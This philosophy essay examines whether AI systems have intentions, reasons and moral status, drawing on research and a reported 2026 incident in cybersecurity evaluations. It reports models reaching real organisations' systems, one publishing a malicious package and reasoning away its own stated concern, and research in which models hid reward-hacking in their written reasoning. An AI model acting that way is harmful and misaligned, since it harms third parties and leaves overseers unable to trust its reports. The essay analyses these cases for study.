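*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical definition of the intention with which an agent acts. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent, provided the outcome were guaranteed to follow it. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them.

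In another of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the insurance money is worth 10 to Bob, the garage is worth 4, and he doesn't care about the car. Burning the garage is then worth 6 to him. We can find out what he intends by guaranteeing one outcome at a time and asking how good it would then be for him to leave the garage alone.

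| Guaranteed outcome | Value of burning the garage | Value of leaving it alone | Did he intend this outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 | |
| He gets the insurance money | 6 | 10 | Yes |
| Alice's car is destroyed | 6 | 0 | No |

In general, let π be what the agent does and π′ something else it could have done. The agent intends a set of outcomes only if, for some π′,

expected value of π ≤ expected value of π′ with those outcomes fixed as π would have made them.

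This gives 6 ≤ 10 for the insurance money, which is true, and 6 ≤ 0 for the car, which is false. The definition also requires that no smaller set of outcomes would be enough. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her tax, and would keep her money if she got only one of these benefits. She intends all three together. She does not intend to receive the charity's newsletter, because the three benefits are enough without it.

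Like Anscombe, Ward and colleagues separate what someone aims at from what she merely foresees. Their definition implies that Knobe's chairman would not intend to harm the environment, although most people say he harms it intentionally.

Researchers cannot directly observe what an AI system values, so the paper adds a test that relies only on behaviour. The test fixes an outcome and checks whether the system acts differently. Researchers trained one program to play a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the program ignored the coin and kept going right, so it had not intended to get the coin. A program trained with coins in many places did change course, which suggests that it had intended to get the coin.

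Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the message added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Because its answer changed once help was already coming, GPT-4 had, by this test, intended its first answer to get the user to seek help.

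In a third case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user named the explosive and said he already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have revealed what the instructions were for, or changed the balance between being helpful and being harmless. Either way, the sentence changed something other than what the researchers meant to change. This is hard to avoid with language models, because researchers usually guarantee an outcome by adding words to a prompt, and those words can have other effects.

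Davidson's climber shows a deeper limitation. He wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope, and if he were going to lose it anyway, holding on would be at least as good for him. So by the definition, he intends to be rid of the weight when his grip loosens, even though it loosens from nerves. Ward and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a nervous driver on his way to murder his uncle accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. They point out that the driver did not know who the pedestrian was, but the climber knows whom he is holding. They could reply that their definition covers only decisions, and the climber never decided to let go. That seems right, but the definition then presupposes that a system has decided something, which is a large part of what the causal theory was supposed to explain.

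The behavioural test also attributes intentions to too many systems. Ward and colleagues accept that it may apply to a very broad range of them. Even a thermostat seems to pass, since it switches the heating off when the room is already warm. They think the test is more appropriate for systems that behave more like perfectly rational agents, and they are unsure how closely language models fit that description.

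### Rewards and reasons

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) considers how systems come to behave as they do and argues that only reinforcement learning produces agents. In supervised learning, trainers correct a system by showing it the right output for each input. In reinforcement learning, the system tries different outputs, receives a numerical reward and adjusts to earn more. Both methods teach a system to respond selectively to its inputs, but only reinforcement learning is sensitive to an output's later benefits. For example, a chess program can learn to give up a pawn because doing so helps it win twenty moves later.

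Language models first learn to predict text, and developers then usually train them further with reinforcement learning. On Butlin's view, a model that had only learned to predict text would not be an agent, however clever its answers were, but the later training could make it one.

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, goes further and says that some of these systems can act for reasons, namely those that use a model of their environment to search ahead and compare where different actions would lead. *Agency as a functional kind* (*Mind & Language*, 2026) makes a similar proposal about agency in general, that an agent is something that can model what would happen if it acted in different ways.

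Dung replies that Butlin has described only the ability to choose actions by calculating the value of their outcomes. A person's brain may make such calculations when it plans how to reach for a cup, but she cannot reflect on them, and they are not her reasons for anything. Dung suggests that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can think about its reasons as reasons and endorse or reject them. He leaves open whether something simpler would be enough.

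By this standard a chess program has no reasons for its moves. A language model might have some, since it can write out the considerations on each side and discard the bad ones. But this counts toward having reasons only if what the model writes affects what it does.

### Do models know why they do things?

In Anscombe's example, a man pumping water can say why he is pumping without guessing. A language model can also give an answer when asked "Why?", so being able to answer is only weak evidence of acting intentionally.

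*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traced some of the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers gave the model a line of verse ending in "grab it", and it produced a second line ending in "rabbit". Features corresponding to "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote one ending in "green".

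This is better evidence of an aim than behaviour alone could provide. The researchers found a state that came before the line and shaped the words leading up to its end, and when they changed the state, the line changed to match. Bishop and Peacocke required this kind of sensitivity when they tried to exclude the climber's case from intentional action. The aim is very small, however, and the researchers say their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

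The same study shows that a model's account of itself can be unreliable. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one internal pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model said it had added the ones and carried the 1. It had presumably learned that explanation from people.

Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. In a second experiment, the researchers trained models in settings where they could earn rewards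 by cheating. The models learned to cheat on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings their written reasoning mentioned the cheat less than 2% of the time.

These results concern tasks that a model can do without writing anything down. Scott Emmons and colleagues (2025) found that a model has much more trouble hiding what it is doing from a reader when the task is too hard to do without written reasoning.

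People also get their own motives wrong, as Davidson's poisoner may, and still have reasons. But such mistakes are a bigger problem for the reason-based view than for Davidson's. Anscombe allowed for occasional mistakes and lies, but she thought that an agent's answer normally expresses knowledge of what she is doing and why. If, three times in four, a model leaves out the consideration that moved it, its answers do not normally express such knowledge, at least for simple questions. So there is somewhat better evidence that language models have aims than that they know their own reasons.

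### Agents without intentions

Many laws depend on what somebody intended. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) worry that companies could escape these laws by using programs that have no intentions. In the United States, for example, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. If a language model invents a list of crimes, Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask whether it did so with malice.

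They propose two remedies. The law can presume that a program intends the foreseeable consequences of what it does, or it can ignore intention and hold the people who designed and used the program to a standard of reasonable care. They would have the law treat the model that invents crimes like a defectively designed product rather than a reckless journalist.

Ayres and Balkin assert that current programs lack human-like intentions, but they hardly argue for it, and their proposal does not depend on it. They think the law considers people's states of mind mainly to protect human liberty, since people may be afraid to speak if an honest mistake can ruin them. Programs have no such liberty to protect. This argument would be just as good if programs had intentions. The intention the law would presume also differs from the one Ward and colleagues define, because it includes side effects such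 as the loss of Alice's car.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, accuse Ayres and Balkin of "metaphysical denial". They argue that legal intent has never simply described a person's state of mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said that he had been joking. The court enforced the agreement because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he was serious. Gervais and Nay conclude that courts can treat an AI system's actions as intentional for particular purposes, and attribute them to the people behind the system, without making the system a legal person.

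The two sides disagree less than this suggests, since both would let courts ascribe intentions and both would hold humans responsible. If Gervais and Nay are right about the law, a court's finding that a program "intended" something would not show whether the program had an aim. *Law-Following AI* (2025) avoids the issue by referring to actions that would be illegal if a human performed them.

Finding the responsible human may be the harder problem. In a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan observes that the law has recognised nonhuman persons for two thousand years, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. These legal persons have always acted through human officeholders whom a court can find, question and replace. An AI agent can act without legal status, and sometimes without any identifiable human in that role.

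### Three organisations that were supposed to be fictional

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and got into another company's systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, belonging to three organisations in all. It published the findings on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*.

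In each run, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information called a flag. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where to look. In fact, the internet connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the environment.

| Model | What it got into | What it concluded about the target | What it did next |
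|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The systems of a real company that it took for the fictional target | That the system was real | Carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The systems of a security company, after publishing a malicious software package | That everything was still part of a simulation | Carried on |
| An internal research model | An application belonging to a company it found while searching for other targets | That the target was simulated, and later that it was real | Stopped |

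It is fairly clear what the models caused. For example, Mythos 5's package was available to the public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Leaving the connection open also helped cause all of this.

Nolan (2026), reporting the disclosure for *Fortune*, wrote that the models "broke out" of the test environment. That verb suggests that they meant to leave as well as that they left, much as "murdered" adds intent to "killed". Anthropic says that none of them deliberately tried to escape, and that they went through an open path.

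The models' aim, as far as anyone can tell, was to find the flag. Mythos 5 provides the best evidence of this. To publish its package it needed an account, which required an email address, so it tried to get a phone number to sign up for one. It could not find a free number, and it tried several ways of raising money to buy one. When these failed, it went back and found an email provider that would accept it. It was much more resourceful than the squirrel at the bird feeder. It would be strange to deny that the model intended to publish the package, either by Hurley's standard of trying different means to the same end or by Ward and colleagues' test.

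It does not follow that Mythos 5 intended to attack a security company. It didn't know that the company existed until the company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware, ran the hidden code, and it took the scanner for part of the exercise. If it acted intentionally at all, its action was intentional under the description "getting into the next machine in the exercise", not "attacking a real company". The case resembles that of the man who didn't know that the plank was Smith's.

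The research model is the clearest evidence on whether the models knew that their targets were real. It worked out that the machine it had entered had no connection with the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped. The fact that the target was real seems to have guided the model, so on Hyman's account the model knew it.

Opus 4.7 also recognised that the system was real, but carried on. Carrying on does not show that it lacked this knowledge, because people often fail to act on what they know. In two of its four runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Elsewhere in the same post, Anthropic gives this reasoning as the explanation whenever a model recognised a real system and carried on, which doesn't quite fit with Opus 4.7 having reasoned this way in only two runs.

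Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation after all, because it did not recognise the authorities that certified its connections and the systems gave the year as 2026. The authorities and the date were genuine, so Mythos 5 had mistaken something real for a pretence, the reverse of the cashier's mistake about the toy gun. Like her, it acted on a false premise, and no corresponding fact guided it.

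All this relies on what the models wrote, which Chen's experiments give some reason to distrust. Mythos 5's argument about the date looks like an excuse for carrying on. It also relies on Anthropic, which concluded that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, and has an interest in that conclusion. Anthropic promised to release one redacted transcript and was discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The written reasoning is most credible for the research model, whose behaviour changed when its stated conclusion changed. But this was a single run rather than an experiment, and Anthropic itself warns against reading much into the comparison.

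### Could a model act voluntarily?

Hyman's definition rules out only ignorance and compulsion. If we apply it directly to the models, Opus 4.7 has the weakest excuse, because it had recognised that the system was real and nobody had threatened it. Mythos 5 was mistaken, and perhaps acted out of ignorance. But we would hesitate to accept that excuse from a person who had considered the truth, dismissed it on poor grounds and never reconsidered it. Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised that the exercise had extended into the real world.

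But the absence of ignorance and compulsion cannot be enough to make something voluntary. The wind doesn't blow out of ignorance or under compulsion, yet it doesn't blow voluntarily. The definition must be meant for beings that can have a choice in Hyman's practical sense, which involves weighing a threat against a sacrifice. Suppose a prompt contains a threat to delete a model unless it helps with a crime. We can weigh deletion against the harm to the victim only if deletion would be bad for the model, and it wouldn't be if nothing is good or bad for the model.

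Alvarez's view is easier to apply, because it requires only control and the ability to refrain. The research model did stop, so systems of this kind can refrain. On her view, a model might act voluntarily in the same literal sense as a person, and whether it can be blamed is a separate question. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada asks whether it could be appropriate to praise, blame or punish an agent built on reinforcement learning. Anthropic responded to Mythos 5's conduct by planning more training. We train people too, but we usually think they are also owed an explanation, or owe us one.

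### Agency and moral status

A being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, 2024) considers two ways an AI system might gain moral status, by being conscious or by being a sufficiently robust agent. The second way is hard to assess until we know which aspect of agency is supposed to matter.

Causing changes is not enough for moral status, since acids do that. Voluntariness is a poor basis for it, because Hyman's weighing applies only to beings for which things can be bad, and such beings already have interests. The ability to reflect on reasons is a more serious candidate, and Kantians have often thought that it gives human beings a special dignity. But babies and most animals lack this ability and we can still wrong them, so it could at most be one basis for moral status.

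That leaves the psychological aspect. Not getting what she wants seems at least somewhat bad for a person, and perhaps the same is true of anything that has desires, conscious or not. The broader claim is hard to believe, because the program that ran past the coin may well have intended, by Ward and colleagues' behavioural test, to reach the end of the level, yet nobody wrongs it by switching off the game. Either the test detects something less than wanting, or wanting something is not enough to make a system capable of being wronged.

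In slides for his talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin says that sentience, the capacity for conscious experiences that feel good or bad, is arguably sufficient for moral status and may also be necessary. If it is necessary, no amount of agency can give a being moral status without it. Dung does not mention consciousness in his five dimensions of agency, so his account allows for a being that scores as high as possible on all of them and feels nothing, though he does not claim that such a being could exist. Anyone who thinks this being would matter morally has to explain why failing to achieve its goals would be bad for it.

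The best explanation may be that the system would care about its aims, meaning that it would keep them across many situations, endorse them on reflection, and give up other things for them. This also draws on the intellectual aspect, but only to show that the aims are the system's own. The flag is a bad example of such an aim, because the prompt supplied it and Anthropic found no evidence in any of the runs that a model was pursuing a goal of its own.
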